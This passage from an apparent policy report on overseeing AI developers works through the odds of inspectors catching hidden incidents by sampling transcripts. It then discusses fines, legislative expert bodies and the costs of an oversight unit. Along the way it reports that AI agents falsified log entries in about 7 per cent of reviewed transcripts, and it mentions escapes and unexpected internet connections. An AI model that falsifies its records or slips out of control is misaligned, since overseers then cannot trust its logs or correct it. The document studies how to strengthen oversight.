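Inspectors can't read every transcript, so they have to choose some. Suppose that 2 per cent of a company's test runs contain an incident that it hasn't reported, and an inspector draws 100 runs at random. Each run has a 98 per cent chance of containing nothing. The chance that all 100 contain nothing is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 per cent. So the chance of finding at least one incident is

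1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

Now suppose that the company gains *G* by staying silent, perhaps because it avoids delaying a release, and pays a fine *F* if the inspector finds an incident. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, silence pays whenever

*G* > *qF*.

With *q* at 0.87, the fine has to be at least 1.15 times the gain to make honesty the better choice. If the company gained $50 million by staying silent, a fine of $58 million would be enough. Without an inspector, the company might face only a 5 per cent chance that an employee would expose it, and the fine would have to be at least $1 billion.

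The same calculation shows how weak some existing penalties are. A single fine at California's maximum of $1 million would deter a company only if it gained less than about $870,000 by staying silent. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, which would deter it only if it gained less than about $260 million.

But a company could report nine-tenths of its incidents and hide only the most embarrassing tenth. The hidden incidents would then be in 0.2 per cent of runs, and the inspector's chance of finding one would fall to 18 per cent.

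| Share of runs with a hidden incident | Chance that 100 random runs include one | Fine needed for each $1 gained by silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | $1.15 |
| 1% | 63% | $1.58 |
| 0.2% | 18% | $5.51 |
| 0.002% (3 in 141,006) | 0.2% | $470 |

The last row uses the three incidents that Anthropic found among its 141,006 test runs. An inspector who read 100 of those runs at random would have had about a 1 in 470 chance of finding any of the three. For an 87 per cent chance, she would have had to read about 69,000.

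Random samples can therefore show whether a problem is common, but they are very unlikely to catch rare, serious incidents. To find those, inspectors need software that searches every log for warning signs, such as an unexpected connection to the internet. They can then read a random sample of the runs the software didn't flag, to estimate how much it misses.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions that may not hold, including that the logs are complete. The transcripts in the Hugging Face review had gaps, and the agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious falsifications, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Even an honest company could therefore hand over incomplete or falsified records.

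The 87 per cent also depends on the inspector recognising every incident she sees. If she missed half of them, it would fall to 63 per cent. It would fall by about as much if half the runs with incidents were missing from the logs. She must also sample from all the company's runs, including those for models it will never release, because she could learn little about the other runs from a batch that the company picked.

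A fine for concealing incidents works only if the company knows about its incidents, cares mainly about money and expects the regulator to collect the fine. American drug-trial sponsors had little reason to expect the regulator to collect. The fine also won't affect a company that never looks at its logs, because that company doesn't know of anything to hide, so only a duty to monitor would change what it does.

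### Who would read it for the legislature

Overseers need people who understand the material. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills. A legislature needs those skills too, to judge whether the government is succeeding.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology that was independent of the president and of industry. Twelve legislators, six from each party, sat on the board that approved its studies. By the mid-1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and had published around 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and their cuts included Congress's budget. The office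 closed in September 1995.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said that it duplicated other bodies' work and was too slow. The complaint about speed was fair, since a major study often took more than a year. At that pace, the company would have replaced a frontier model several times before a report on it came out. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office with new funding, but the studies would need to be faster.

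The GAO has taken over part of the job. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of about 50 people, and the team more than doubled in size within a few years. It explains new technologies to members and audits how federal agencies use them. The GAO has a legal right to most agencies' records, so it could examine how well the government's AI testers do their work. It has no general right to a private company's records, though it can see some that relate to federal contracts. Its independence depends on Congress's goodwill. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half, but Congress did not enact the cut.

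Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is much smaller, with roughly a dozen permanent staff and some doctoral students on short placements. It is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. These are a good way for an MP to learn what a frontier model is, but the office does not investigate companies and can't demand information from them. A Commons select committee usually has fewer than ten staff of its own, who have to cover everything done by the government department it oversees.

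MPs could rely on AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but it is part of the government they are supposed to scrutinise. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute. The request was still unconfirmed almost two months later, in the week of 7 September, when the committee wrote to the director to ask for urgent arrangements.

Pay makes it hard for overseers to recruit technical experts. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic was offering research engineers in the United States more than $300,000, excluding shares. A specialist on the staff of a Commons committee earns around £50,000. The companies also have far more people, with several thousand at OpenAI alone. A legislature can't match a developer's expertise, so it would have to decide what a few people could usefully do.

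A small unit could help a committee a good deal by improving its questions. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that a duty to provide information works only if the government knows enough to ask for the right things. They describe a cycle in which officials choose what data to request, analyse what they receive and use it to decide what to request next. The unit could do this work for the committee. For example, if members asked about escapes and a company answered with a count of affected organisations, the unit could point out the mismatch and draft a follow-up the same day. It could also read auditors' reports and advise on what to cut before publication.

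A unit of 12 specialists with an average salary of £120,000 would cost about £2 million a year, assuming pensions, taxes and other employment costs added 40 per cent. Computing power for two reviews on the scale of the Hugging Face one would add about £600,000. Commissioning moderate audits of four developers, at roughly £750,000 each, would bring the total to £5.6 million, plus the cost of a secure office. Parliament could make the developers pay for the audits, as banks pay for section 166 reports, reducing its own share to about £2.6 million. By comparison, Norway spends nearly £4 million a year on its intelligence overseers.

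Parliament would find it harder to recruit these specialists than to fund them. It would have to pay most of them more than it pays MPs, and a developer could still double their salaries. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move to or from the companies, but a long one would put off many of the few qualified candidates. Terms of two or three years might suit both sides, because somebody who has been away from a developer for longer than that will know less and less about how the current models work.
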